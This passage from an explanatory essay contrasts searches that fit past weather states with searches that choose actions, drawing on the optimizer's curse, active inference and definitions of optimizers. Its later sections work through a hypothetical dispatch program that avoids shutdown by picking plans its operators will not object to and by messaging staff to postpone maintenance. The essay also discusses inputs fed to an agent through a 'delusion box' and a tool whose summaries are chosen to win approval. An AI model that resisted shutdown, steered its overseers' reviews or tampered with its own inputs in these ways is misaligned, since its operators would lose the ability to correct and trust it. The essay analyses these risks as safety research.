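| Two earlier active inference methods | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary inference | No | 0% | 48% |
| Inference with the entropy correction | No | 0% | 52% |

The information term was enough to send these agents to the cue, but other kinds of planner would not need it. The policy "visit the cue, then go to the arm it indicates" always wins, while guessing wins half the time, so a planner that compared complete policies by expected reward would also visit the cue. The two methods that failed did so because they could not take into account how the cue would help later. All the agents also preferred the arm with the reward, so the experiment does not show what an agent that sought only knowledge would do.

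In a second maze, the results of moves depended partly on chance, and visiting the cue carried a small penalty. The new method still visited the cue and succeeded every time. One of the earlier methods visited the cue in 66 percent of episodes and succeeded in 61 percent. It undervalues the cue because it scores only fixed sequences of actions.

In a third task, agents had to find a key and unlock a door. They succeeded in 89 percent of episodes both with the information term and with the entropy correction alone, because they came across the information they needed as they moved around. Agents with the information term took longer, averaging 30.7 steps compared with 27.3.

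### Whether an aim of knowing is harmless

The goal of learning more seems safer than the goal of lowering costs or reducing rain, and simulations in *Information is Power* (2021) partly support this. An agent trained to maximize information gain generally sought out moving objects and watched them without interfering. The researchers also scripted a policy to control the environment as well as possible. In two of the environments, this policy went to the nearest moving object and froze it, which kept uncertainty about the objects low.

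Certainty can therefore come from observing something or controlling it, and a small difference in the score can determine which a program chooses. Suppose someone could push the storm north. That would leave no uncertainty about its track, while the best flight would leave 0.47 bits. A program that minimized the final uncertainty would push the storm. But the expected information gain from pushing is zero, because a reading taken afterward could not reduce the uncertainty any further.

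This answer depends on calculating both entropies in the formula for the world after the push. If a programmer mistakenly kept the original 1 bit as the starting uncertainty, the formula would count the push as a gain of 1 bit, and so would reward control. The mistake is harmless when the unknown is already settled, like this morning's wind, but matters when the unknown lies in the future. Forecasts that alter the data used to score them can create a similar problem.

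Information gain, even when calculated correctly, does not measure the damage an experiment causes. Engineers can learn a lot about a bridge by loading it until it collapses, but a score based only on information gain would not favor testing a scale model over a bridge that people are using.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a general result about the dangers of exploration for agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behavior in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never be sure that an untried course of action isn't better, so it has to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues assume only that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, whereas much research on learning agents assumes that every mistake is reversible.

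Under that assumption, any event we could name will, with probability 1, either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. The title refers to the agent's own destruction, but the theorem also applies to the destruction of a laboratory. The theorem doesn't establish how long this would take, and it doesn't cover agents that can rule out some environments in advance.

The theorem is about reward-seeking agents, but one of them, Inq, bases its probability of exploring on the expected information gain. Cohen and colleagues use the same quantity more safely in an agent called Mentee. The more information Mentee expects from exploring, the more likely it is to let a mentor choose its actions for a while, so its safety while exploring depends on the mentor's judgment. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls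 to zero.

Information gain also does not account for the resources used to obtain it. Suppose several aircraft could fly to the trough in the storm example, each with an independent 90 percent chance of a correct reading. The first flight gains 0.53 bits, the second 0.21 and the third 0.12. Every further flight adds a little, so a search that maximized only information gain would send every available aircraft. With a penalty of 0.15 bits per flight, it would send two.

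### The dark room

Critics of active inference argue that an agent that minimizes surprise should find a dark, quiet room and never leave. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) discusses this "dark room problem" for an agent implemented as a working program. If this agent prefers events that its current model predicts with confidence, it has a reason to stay with what it knows. Changing one scaling parameter makes it choose actions that should improve its model instead.

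In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau made a related argument about agents with a "delusion box" that lets them replace their own inputs. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would set the box to produce a predictable sequence, because real observations might cause errors. A knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because inputs it wrote itself reveal nothing about the outside world. Ring and Orseau argued for these claims but did not fully prove them. Their knowledge-seeking agent maximizes the entropy of its inputs, so noise could distract it.

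Supporters of active inference reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* says that most agents would find being shut in a dark room highly surprising. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark add in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions about the body are innate and weighted heavily. An animal that predicts it will be well fed registers hunger as an error and corrects it by finding food.

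They were answering Sun and Firestone (2020), who had argued that some reasons for leaving the room have nothing to do with useful exploration. People dance, read poetry and ride roller coasters, sometimes for the sake of surprise. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone describe the reply as an appeal to optimism, because it relies on creatures predicting favorable outcomes. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that this label explains little, since a creature that expected to live in the dark would be just as "optimistic" when it looked for a dark room.

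If an engineer built such expectations into a machine, they would work as a goal. A prediction of being well fed has the same effect as a desire for food if the machine keeps it despite contrary evidence and acts to make it true. This resembles wishful thinking, in which a wish is held as a belief, except that the machine also acts to fulfill it. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar distinction: minimizing free energy produces only an epistemic fit unless the agent has preferences, in which case it also favors outcomes the agent values.

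In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead that minimizing prediction error over the long term leads an agent to investigate its surroundings, and so to leave the room, even if it has no innate expectation of food or comfort. But an agent that explores for this reason needs the same limits on the resources it uses and the damage it does as any other agent that seeks information.

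## What each search does with errors in the model

A candidate can score well because it is good or because the predictor overrates it. A wrapper selects by score alone, so it favors both kinds, and the more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to reach one that the predictor badly overrates. This happens whether the candidates are estimates or actions, but the resulting errors are much easier to find in estimates.

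### The optimizer's curse

Suppose that ten options are all worth exactly 0, and that each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by 1.54. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options and 0.85 with three. It keeps growing as options are added, but more slowly, reaching about 3.2 with a thousand options and 4.9 with a million.

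The proof is short. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ its estimate. If $s$ is the option with the highest estimate and $b$ is the one that is truly best, then

$$\hat{v}_s - v_s \;\ge\; \hat{v}_s - v_b \;\ge\; \hat{v}_b - v_b$$

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $s$. The error on the right averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero.

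The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73 percent of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) Errors that affect every option equally don't change the choice. If a weather model overstates the rain by 10 millimeters under every seeding plan, the same plan still ranks first.

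One remedy is to adjust high estimates downward. Suppose the true values of ten options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, as the errors do. The best guess of an option's value is then half its estimate, because errors and real differences contribute equally to the spread. The highest estimate will average about 2.2, and the option with that estimate will be worth about 1.1 on average. The background term in 4D-Var makes a similar correction when it pulls a fitted state toward the earlier forecast. Ben-Haim (2019) points out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that this remedy is difficult to apply because somebody has to supply the probabilities.

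### Accurate models with a few bad predictions

More data would reduce random errors, but some errors remain however much data there is. The following numbers fit an example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026). The benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99 percent of the maximum dose, and then drops to 0 at the maximum. An analyst fits a straight line through zero to unlimited data on randomly chosen doses.

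The line is within 1.5 of the true benefit for 99 percent of doses, so it would do well in an ordinary test of accuracy. But the line keeps rising with dose, so a search for the best dose picks the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is 0. A second line fitted to separate data would be the same, so it would appear to confirm the prediction.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a program that assigns refugees to 43 locations in the United States to help them find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. When they optimized the assignments with a fitted model and evaluated the result with such models, the estimated gain was around 60 percent. Of 55 papers they found in *Management Science* that optimized decisions in this general way, 53 relied on a model to estimate the benefit.

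### Starting states that make up for a faulty model

A search for a past state can exploit the predictor's errors too. Suppose the true state is 10 and the world multiplies it by 2.2, so an accurate instrument later reads 22. The model only doubles its input, and the first estimate of the state is 9. A search that fits the reading without a background term will move the estimate to 11, because twice 11 is 22. The new estimate fits the reading perfectly but is 1 too high, so it is no closer to the true state than the first estimate was.

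A different model can expose the problem. One that multiplies by 2.3 predicts 20.7 from the original estimate and 25.3 from the fitted one. Fitting the estimate removed the first model's error but more than doubled the second model's.

Vonich and Hakim made this comparison with real weather. They took 732 GraphCast forecasts, started twice a day throughout 2020, and adjusted each starting state until the forecast followed the next two weeks of ERA5 as closely as possible. The mean squared error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. The search used the weather it was trying to reproduce, so a forecaster could not have run it in advance.

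They then started Pangu-Weather from the same states. Its average improvement peaked at 21 percent, four days into the forecast, when GraphCast's was 62 percent. Some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Two years earlier, Vonich and Hakim had tried the method on a single event, the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, and found similar improvements in both models. That result had suggested that errors in GraphCast played little part, but the results from the larger sample contradicted this.

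The difference between the models probably overstates how much of each change was specific to GraphCast's errors, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two starting states. It also has no input for vertical wind or rain, and the team had to interpolate the states onto its finer grid.

Some of the changes may have been real corrections. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other research, including measurements from weather balloons, suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But GraphCast learned from ERA5, so it is hard to tell errors in the data from errors in the model.

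### A second model as referee

In November, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model during the search. Their search adjusted both the starting state and GraphCast, using low-rank adaptation, a method that adds a small set of corrections to a network's weights. The corrections had about half a percent as many adjustable numbers as GraphCast itself.

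The first experiment compared the two kinds of change on 36 start dates in 2017. Over ten days, changing only the state reduced GraphCast's error by 79 percent, changing only the weights by 76 percent, and changing both by 80 percent. A good fit therefore could not show whether the state or the model had been wrong.

Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather to decide which changes to the state to keep. In each round, the computer calculated a change to the state and a change to GraphCast's weights, and ran both models from the new state. If both forecasts improved, it kept the change to the state. If only GraphCast's improved, it kept the change to the weights instead. Otherwise it kept neither. In the first 200 rounds, which fitted five days of weather, it kept the change to the state 17 percent of the time and the change to the weights 45 percent of the time.

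The table shows how much the final change to the state, with the weights fixed, reduced the typical error in 500-hectopascal height over ten days.

| Search | Improvement in GraphCast | Improvement in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast alone decides | 79% | 14% |
| Both models must improve | 31% | 21% |

The gap between the models narrowed from 64 percentage points (before rounding) to 10. GraphCast lost little overall, because its error still fell by 75 percent when the team applied the changes to the state and the weights together.

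The gap narrowed mostly because GraphCast improved less. Pangu-Weather gained only 7 points, and on half the dates it would have done better with the original search, stopped at the right moment. The weight changes are also hard to interpret as corrections to GraphCast. Without the matching change to the state, they improved the forecast by 7 percent on the first day but made it 9 percent worse on the fifth. Vonich and Hakim say the weight changes may reflect overfitting and now have doubts about their earlier claim that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days.

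In the example with one number, requiring both models' predictions to improve would stop the estimate at about 9.6, where the second model predicts 22. The search would then raise the first model's multiplier from 2 to 2.3 to remove the remaining mismatch. The estimate would be closer to the true state of 10, but the multiplier would overshoot the correct value of 2.2 because the second model is also wrong. If both models doubled their input, the rule would let the estimate reach 11.

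### Making the rain disappear

Ueyama and colleagues encountered the same problem when they searched for ways to reduce rain in GenCast's forecasts. They used 219 extreme events from 2022 that GenCast had forecast successfully. For each event, the search changed the temperature and wind at a single moment to reduce the predicted rain over the next 12 hours in a box about 4 degrees across.

The team compared direct optimization with guided sampling. Direct optimization adjusts the temperatures and winds directly over 50 rounds, using a technique that other researchers had developed for attacking weather forecasts. GenCast produces a forecast by starting with random noise and removing some of it in each of 20 steps. Guided sampling shifts the intermediate results toward less rain, while GenCast's own steps keep pulling them toward weather like that in its training data.

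Direct optimization removed nearly all the rain from the box. In some maps, especially those for India and Mozambique, the rain vanished without any increase nearby. Guided sampling removed less and moved some rain into neighboring areas, which is more plausible because the moisture has to go somewhere. Direct optimization also made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, although this kind of rain forms mainly lower down.

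Direct optimization disturbed the pattern of extreme rain over the rest of the globe far more than guided sampling did, though the maps could give the impression that it had no side effects. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged pattern, direct optimization scored between 0.47 and 0.58, while guided sampling scored at least 0.96.

The team repeated the interventions in GraphCast to see whether they depended on GenCast's peculiarities. In the table, success is the share of places with extreme rain where the intervention brought the rain below the extreme threshold.

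| Method | Rain removed in GenCast | Success in GenCast | Rain removed in GraphCast | Success in GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct optimization | 95% | 100% | 48% | 81% |
| Guided sampling, weakest | 31% | 78% | 15% | 43% |
| Guided sampling, medium | 72% | 99.7% | 43% | 81% |
| Guided sampling, strongest | 85% | 100% | 56% | 89% |

Direct optimization lost half its effect in GraphCast, while the strongest guided sampling lost about a third. This supports the view that guided interventions depend less on errors in a single model, but the weakest guided sampling also lost half its effect. An intervention that looks unphysical still removed 48 percent of the rain in GraphCast, so either part of its effect is real or the two models share some errors.

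### Errors that models have in common

GraphCast, GenCast and Pangu-Weather may well share errors because they were all trained on ERA5. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines an error that appears in learned weather models of very different designs. In physics-based models, very small disturbances grow extremely fast at first, and the smaller they are, the faster they grow, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In most learned models, small disturbances grow at about the same rate whatever their size.

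Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a simplified chaotic system, and the effect appeared only in networks trained on complete or nearly complete data. The omission also seems to make forecasts more accurate. A version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time lacks the effect, and its forecasts remain useful for 9.3 days. The one-hour version comes closer to having the effect, but its forecasts remain useful for only 2.0 days.

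A search for small interventions could easily exploit this error. A model that understates how quickly small disturbances grow may make the result of a slight push to the atmosphere look more certain than it is, and another learned model could show the same false certainty. NeuralGCM also fails to reproduce this rapid growth, even though it is partly physics-based.

A fully physics-based model would be a more independent check. Pu's team used one to confirm their worst-case errors for a typhoon forecast, but Ueyama and colleagues have not yet run this check for rainfall. They warn that such a model may quickly damp a change that is out of balance with the surrounding air. If an intervention failed in the model, it could be hard to tell whether the idea was wrong or the team had introduced the change badly.

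### Checking an estimate and checking an action

Meteorologists can test a fitted state by checking how well it predicts observations left out of the search, but some observations may not expose an error. In the example where the model doubles its input but the world multiplies by 2.2, another reading of the later value would also be near 22 and seem to confirm the wrong estimate of 11. A separate reading of the starting state would be near 10 and reveal the mistake. Vonich and Hakim call for tests against independent observations for a similar reason, since they used ERA5 both to fit their states and to score them.

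After an action, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If a town stays dry after a cloud-seeding flight, for example, there is no record of how much rain would have fallen without the flight. Bastani and colleagues point out that held-back data can test a model's predictions of past outcomes but cannot directly test a policy that would have made different decisions.

The US government ran into this difficulty with Project Stormfury, which tried to weaken hurricanes between 1962 and 1983. Crews dropped silver iodide from aircraft to encourage clouds to grow outside the ring of strongest winds, hoping the storm would spread out. According to NOAA, they seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and the winds fell by 10 to 30 percent on four of those days.

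Later observations showed that unseeded hurricanes often went through similar changes. They also contained too little supercooled water (liquid water below its freezing point) for seeding to have much effect. NOAA now attributes the apparent successes to researchers' inability to distinguish the effects of seeding from a hurricane's natural behavior. According to the National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction*, the project would have needed several hundred experiments to test its idea, and suitable storms were rare.

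Randomization solves this problem when there are enough cases. If a coin toss decides which storms to seed, natural changes will affect seeded and unseeded storms about equally, and the remaining difference estimates the effect of seeding. The contrail trial at American Airlines randomized flights in the same way. Researchers can also use past random decisions to evaluate a new policy. They look only at cases where the random choice matched what the policy would have chosen, and give more weight to matches that were less likely. Bastani and colleagues favor this method because it needs no model of the unobserved outcomes, but with 43 possible locations for each refugee, few cases match and the estimate is noisy.

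Researchers cannot run a randomized trial of cooling the planet because there is only one Earth, so models are the main check available before acting. Dubey and colleagues had to test their ocean-cooling pattern by replaying it in two other models.

Undetected errors also have different consequences in the two searches. A wrong estimate of the atmosphere can lead to a bad forecast or decision, but new observations will help correct the next estimate. An action based on a wrong prediction changes the world directly, and measuring the result afterward may not undo the damage.

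Suppose each of ten seeding plans would actually add $1 million to a town's flood damage, and the predictor's estimate for each plan has an independent error with a standard deviation of $1 million. A program chooses the option with the lowest predicted damage, and doing nothing is one of the options. With only one plan to consider, it would wrongly seed 16 percent of the time. With all ten, at least one plan would look better than doing nothing 82 percent of the time, so the program would seed and make the flood worse.

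Requiring a predicted saving of at least $2 million would reduce that figure to about 1 percent, but would also rule out some plans that really help. In either case, the program's only goal is the one the town gave it, to reduce flood damage. The harm comes from errors in the predictions.

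## Whether the search over actions supplies a goal

The cloud-seeding program has a goal, to reduce flood damage, and the weather model inside it has none. It is natural to think that the goal came in with the search. But a forecasting center also runs a search around a weather model, and few people would say that estimating this morning's weather gives a computer a goal. The argument for treating the two searches differently has five steps:

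1. The predictor's answers do not depend on which outcome anyone prefers.
2. A fitting search ranks candidates by their agreement with evidence that is already fixed.
3. So changing what people want does not change its answer.
4. An action search ranks candidates by their predicted outcomes, so changing what people want changes what the system does.
5. Therefore only the action search adds goal-directedness.

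Premises 1 and 2 are the least secure, because a forecast can change the data later used to score it, and training might produce a predictor with goals of its own. The next two sections test the premises against these possibilities.

The example with one number illustrates steps 3 and 4. Let $y$ be the instrument's reading and $t$ the doubled value that the engineer wants. The best estimate $x$ and the best push $d$ are

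$$x = 10 + \frac{y - 20}{4} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{t - 20}{4}$$

A forecaster who sees a reading of 24 estimates 11, even if they would have preferred a reading of 30. An engineer's preference does change the action, because getting a reading of 30 instead of 24 takes a push of 2.5 instead of 1.

A search over states and a search over actions both keep a candidate because of what the predictor calculates from it, but they differ in what would cause the calculated result. Given a candidate state with a hurricane over Miami, a weather model calculates the pressures that barometers there should have shown. A real hurricane would cause those readings, but adding one to the estimate doesn't affect the barometers. A schedule that starts a gas plant, however, scores well because carrying it out should prevent a blackout.

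Step 4 assumes that something acts on the search's answer. If the researchers searching for a worse heat wave asked for the coldest week instead of the hottest, the search would return a different starting state, but the actual weather would not change. A search for the most informative flight satisfies this assumption, because forecasters who wanted to know about a different storm would send the aircraft elsewhere. That system therefore has a goal, even though the goal is knowledge.

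The word "only" in step 5 applies to a comparison between two kinds of search, not to every way of giving a machine a goal. The ship that holds its position by heading back at half the remaining distance per hour does not need to search at sea, because an engineer found the rule beforehand and the ship's computer just has to multiply.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base the Scientist AI proposal on a similar distinction. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. Its answers should depend on its data and prior assumptions, never on how desirable the effects of an answer would be. Separate, auditable code supplies any agency the system needs.

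Part of that code decides whether to release an answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system answers and if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 5 percent, the log-odds rise by 1.65, so the system stays silent with a threshold of 1 and answers with a threshold of 2. This is a search over two actions, with a small goal written where an auditor can read it. The paper's guarantees concern goals that arise inside the predictor, and they do not stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent.

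### Definitions of an optimizer

Researchers have defined "optimizer" in several ways, some of which treat estimating the weather and scheduling power plants alike. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) require an optimizer to search internally for outputs, plans or similar things that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer because it searches for nothing, although the person who designed it was one.

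Both 4D-Var and a dispatch program (one that schedules power plants) meet this definition. An ordinary image classifier generally does not, and a weather model such as GraphCast probably doesn't either. The definition therefore distinguishes wrappers from predictors but doesn't distinguish between wrappers. That suited its purpose of studying trained networks that might themselves run a search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

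Demski (2019) objects in *Selection vs Control* that the definition leaves out machines that pursue a target without searching. A selection process can evaluate any candidate, and only its final answer matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path on which every step matters.

Fitting a past state is selection, because the computer can try many atmospheres and keep one. Dispatch combines selection with control. The program compares thousands of schedules inside the computer, but the town can use only one that night. Demski likewise describes chess programs as controllers with a search inside, and compares the distinction between selection and control to that between map and territory. We can judge the search by its results within the model, but the controller's success depends on what really happens.

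Demski also considers a simpler criterion, whether a process works offline toward one final answer or online, where each output matters as it comes. This criterion would blur the difference, because a forecasting center would count as online. It has to produce a usable estimate every few hours, and it builds each one on the last. Demski ends up somewhat unsure where the boundary lies.

Joar Skalse, who worked with Hubinger on the 2019 paper, draws a different distinction in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). He says a system can be an optimizer because it solves a mathematical optimization problem or because it pushes its surroundings toward some state. A program that solves linear programs is an optimizer in the mathematical sense, but if someone connected it to an environment without much thought, we would have no reason to expect its answers to push the environment in any particular direction.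 A simple learning agent that looks up its actions in a table can push its environment in a consistent direction without running any internal optimization.

Skalse's example fits power scheduling well, because linear programs often set power plants' output. A solver on a test bench affects no plants. It becomes part of a system that optimizes its surroundings once engineers make its variables stand for plant outputs and connect its answers to the plants, as in a control room. 4D-Var remains an optimizer only in the mathematical sense.

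*Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* illustrates a similar distinction with rocks. Finding the biggest rock in a list of sizes only requires searching the list, while acquiring the biggest rock requires acting in the world. The essay tentatively argues that only the second kind of optimization is dangerous, but expresses uncertainty about whether the distinction is real.

### Solvers as physical processes

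Skalse argues that making a system better at solving problems does not by itself make it act on the world. Of two computers that solve linear programs, one might try to stop people from turning it off, while the other might still be the better solver. Skalse was responding to Nick Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* that software with a sufficiently powerful search might plan to acquire more computing resources and remove people who could interrupt it.

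A commenter on Skalse's post objected that every solver is a physical process. A computer that solves a logic puzzle rearranges matter until the matter represents a solution, so it already optimizes part of its surroundings. On this view, only engineering confines the effects to the computer, and it can fail.

Another commenter replied that optimizing the world requires feedback from the world. Any computer warms the room, but a program that looks for a short route through a list of cities does not select routes for how much they warm it. If the score depends only on numbers inside the computer, the search selects only for states inside the computer. The objector answered that those numbers are physical too. They are, but that does not make the program select routes that warm the room more.

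The reply has an exception, which its author pointed out. Suppose a computer searches for the program that solves a problem fastest by running the candidates and timing them. A program that somehow went online and bought more hardware could win through its effects outside the computer. Scoring candidates with a fixed formula for speed, rather than by timing them, would remove this reason to select it. The score in 4D-Var uses stored readings and an earlier forecast, but not the time the computer takes.

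4D-Var is a counterexample to another suggestion from the discussion, that the difference lies in how much the optimizer knows about its environment. Its weather model contains a great deal of knowledge about the world, and the search uses all of it to describe past weather.

### Disturbing the system

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling into a valley qualifies, but a satellite does not, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

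A computer running gradient descent also meets the definition. In the one-number example, if someone overwrites the candidate with 50 partway through the search, it is within 0.002 of 11 again twenty rounds later. The definition therefore covers both 4D-Var and dispatch, at least when the search reliably finds the same minimum.

An experiment can also distinguish a dispatch program from 4D-Var by disturbing the world rather than the computer. If a power plant fails, a dispatch program that measures and replans will start another plant to restore the supply. If the weather changes, 4D-Var will update its estimate but do nothing to the weather. A dispatch program that only prints a schedule the day before would not restore the supply either.

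| Definition | 4D-Var | Dispatch program |
|---|---|---|
| Internal search with an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| Selection or control (Demski) | Selection | Selection inside a controller |
| Solves an optimization problem (Skalse) | Yes | Yes |
| Optimizes its surroundings (Skalse) | No | Yes, once connected to the plants |
| Returns to a target after a disturbance (Flint) | Only the computer's memory | The computer's memory, and the grid if the program replans |

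The definitions that separate the two loops all take into account what happens outside the computer. We still need to do this if we define an agent, as a comment on Skalse's post does, as an optimizer that searches over what its own action should be. A forecasting program chooses, in a sense, what to report, so to classify it correctly we have to ask whether its score counts the effects of reporting.

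### When the added goal is dangerous

Keeping a town's power bill low is an ordinary goal. Because of how it is scored, a dispatch program does not resist being switched off, despite the worry that a program with almost any goal might.

In the example of the town with even odds of low wind, committing 80 MW costs $2,400 on average. If someone switches the program off before it commits any power, the town has to rely on emergency power, at an expected cost of $6,000. Let $s$ be the probability of this happening. The full expected cost of plan $a$ is

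$$E(a) = (1 - s)\,C(a) + s\,C_0$$

where $C(a)$ is the cost if the program stays on and $C_0$ is the $6,000.

An ordinary dispatch program calculates only $C(a)$. Its variables are the outputs of power plants, and none represents the computer it runs on. Even if a programmer added the rest of the formula, the choice would stay the same as long as $s$ was the same for every plan. With $s$ at 10 percent, 80 MW is still the best commitment, with an expected cost of $2,760. The formula would favor resisting shutdown only if the predictor indicated that some available action would make shutdown less likely.

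The first of four changes to consider is a wider action space, for example one that lets the program send messages to staff. If the predictor still covers only wind, demand and prices, it predicts the same bill whatever the message, so the search does not rank a message asking staff to leave the program running above any other. The program might still send a harmful message by accident, because predictions about unfamiliar inputs can be badly wrong.

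Now suppose that the program can again only set plant outputs, but its predictor also covers the operators, who review each plan. There is a 20 percent chance that they would switch the program off if it committed 80 MW, which looks extravagant to them, and no chance if it committed 60 MW. The expected cost is now $3,120 for 80 MW and $2,800 for 60 MW, so the program chooses 60 MW. It has made its own shutdown less likely just by setting plant outputs. Limiting the program to a small set of actions is therefore less protection than it seems when the predictor also predicts how people will react.

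Predicting people's reactions can be useful. For example, an airline might want a route planner that can predict which plans its dispatchers would reject. But the same ability could help a program get a bad plan past its reviewers.

With both changes, the program could ask staff to postpone some maintenance. If the message cut the chance of shutdown from 10 to 1 percent, the expected bill would fall from $2,760 to $2,436, so the program would send it, although the score has no term for survival. If the operators managed better without the program, so that $C_0$ was lower than $C(a)$, the same formula would favor a message asking them to switch it off.

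By itself, a longer planning horizon does little more than let the program trade one hour against another, as it does with a battery. It matters more once the program can influence its own shutdown. Suppose postponing the maintenance costs $500 in overtime and protects the program from shutdown for a week. A program that plans for one night would not pay the $500, because it would save only $324, but one that plans for seven similar nights would pay, because it would save $2,268.

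Feedback lets a program work against people without any model of them. Suppose an operator turns a plant down by hand after a noise complaint. A program that follows a fixed schedule would not react, but one that measures the supply and replans would detect a shortfall and might turn the plant back up, unless someone had told it to leave the plant alone. If the predictor also learns from the results, it may learn to predict more than anyone intended. For example, a program that tried different messages could learn from later bills that some messages keep it running.

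These changes roughly match the account of agency in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Internet access provides many, since the head of an organization could now do the whole job remotely. In the paper's account of how someone could turn a predictor into an agent, the user also gives the predictor feedback by supplying the observations that follow each action.

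A system that can propose any plan in words has a far larger action space than a dispatch program. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes good use of available resources, including the AI itself. A system that plans in words might therefore recommend giving itself a bigger role. A dispatch program can't make that recommendation because it chooses only among lists of plant outputs.

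### A classifier that plays chess

Some critics of the 2025 paper think it separates agents from other systems too sharply. Someone could train a network to classify chess moves by quality, which sounds harmless, and then call its outputs "moves". Nothing inside the network would have changed, but it would now be playing chess.

Renaming the network's outputs has no effect until a program uses them to choose moves. A program that always plays the top-rated move is a wrapper with a very short search. If it always played the lowest-rated move instead, the same network would help it lose, so the wrapper determines whether the system plays to win or to lose.

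The critics are right that the wrapper may contribute little besides a goal. If "quality" means the probability of winning, the network has already summarized each move's consequences, and the wrapper only has to pick the move with the highest number. Someone who read the wrapper would learn the system's goal but almost nothing about how well the system could achieve it.

The objection has more force when a predictor learns from people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that language models learn to continue text written by people who have goals, and may imitate those goals, including self-preservation. Carrying out what such a model writes could put a goal into effect without any search over actions. A weather model does not have this problem because its training data record the atmosphere, not people pursuing goals.

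Bengio's team hopes to avoid it by changing the training data. If someone wrote that AI will never surpass humans, the data would record that this person made the claim, and the predictor would separately estimate whether the claim is true. A stated goal would likewise be recorded as a fact about the person who expressed it. The team sets out requirements for this conversion but does not provide a finished algorithm.

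### People who act on an estimate

Another objection is that a predictive model's fitted state still becomes part of a goal-directed system if people act on its forecasts, as when a mayor evacuates a town because of one.

That is correct, but the goal belongs to the mayor. If the mayor ignored every forecast, or evacuated only in good weather, 4D-Var would still return the same state from the same observations. By contrast, the dispatch program that anticipates its operators commits 80 MW if they never intervene and 60 MW if they might, because it chooses its output for the result, which depends on how they respond.

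An estimate can still do harm, but people can change what they do with it without the search working against them.

### Tool AI

A computer could also search for actions and leave people to carry them out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 as a safer form of advanced AI. His essay, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, criticized the research institute for assuming that very capable AI would have to be an agent.

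In Karnofsky's terms, a "tool" calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then explains the result to a user. An "agent" makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the action can replace the action with a display of the result.

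A tool in this sense still searches over actions with an interventional objective. It lacks only an actuator, which a user can supply. Scientist AI differs because its predictor is not supposed to rank actions by desirability.

Karnofsky anticipated the concern that a tool might do dangerous things to collect better data. He argued that the tool would treat its data as fixed, and if more would help, it could explain what it needed and why. He also addressed the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power. He said the remedy was security measures, since people in such a hurry would probably ignore theories of how to make an agent safe.

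The display step is harder to make safe than it sounds, because a summary of a complicated plan has to leave things out and could omit the drawback that matters most to the user. If the programmers chose summaries by how often users approved them, the tool would be searching for words that win approval, which is another search over actions, with the user as part of the environment.

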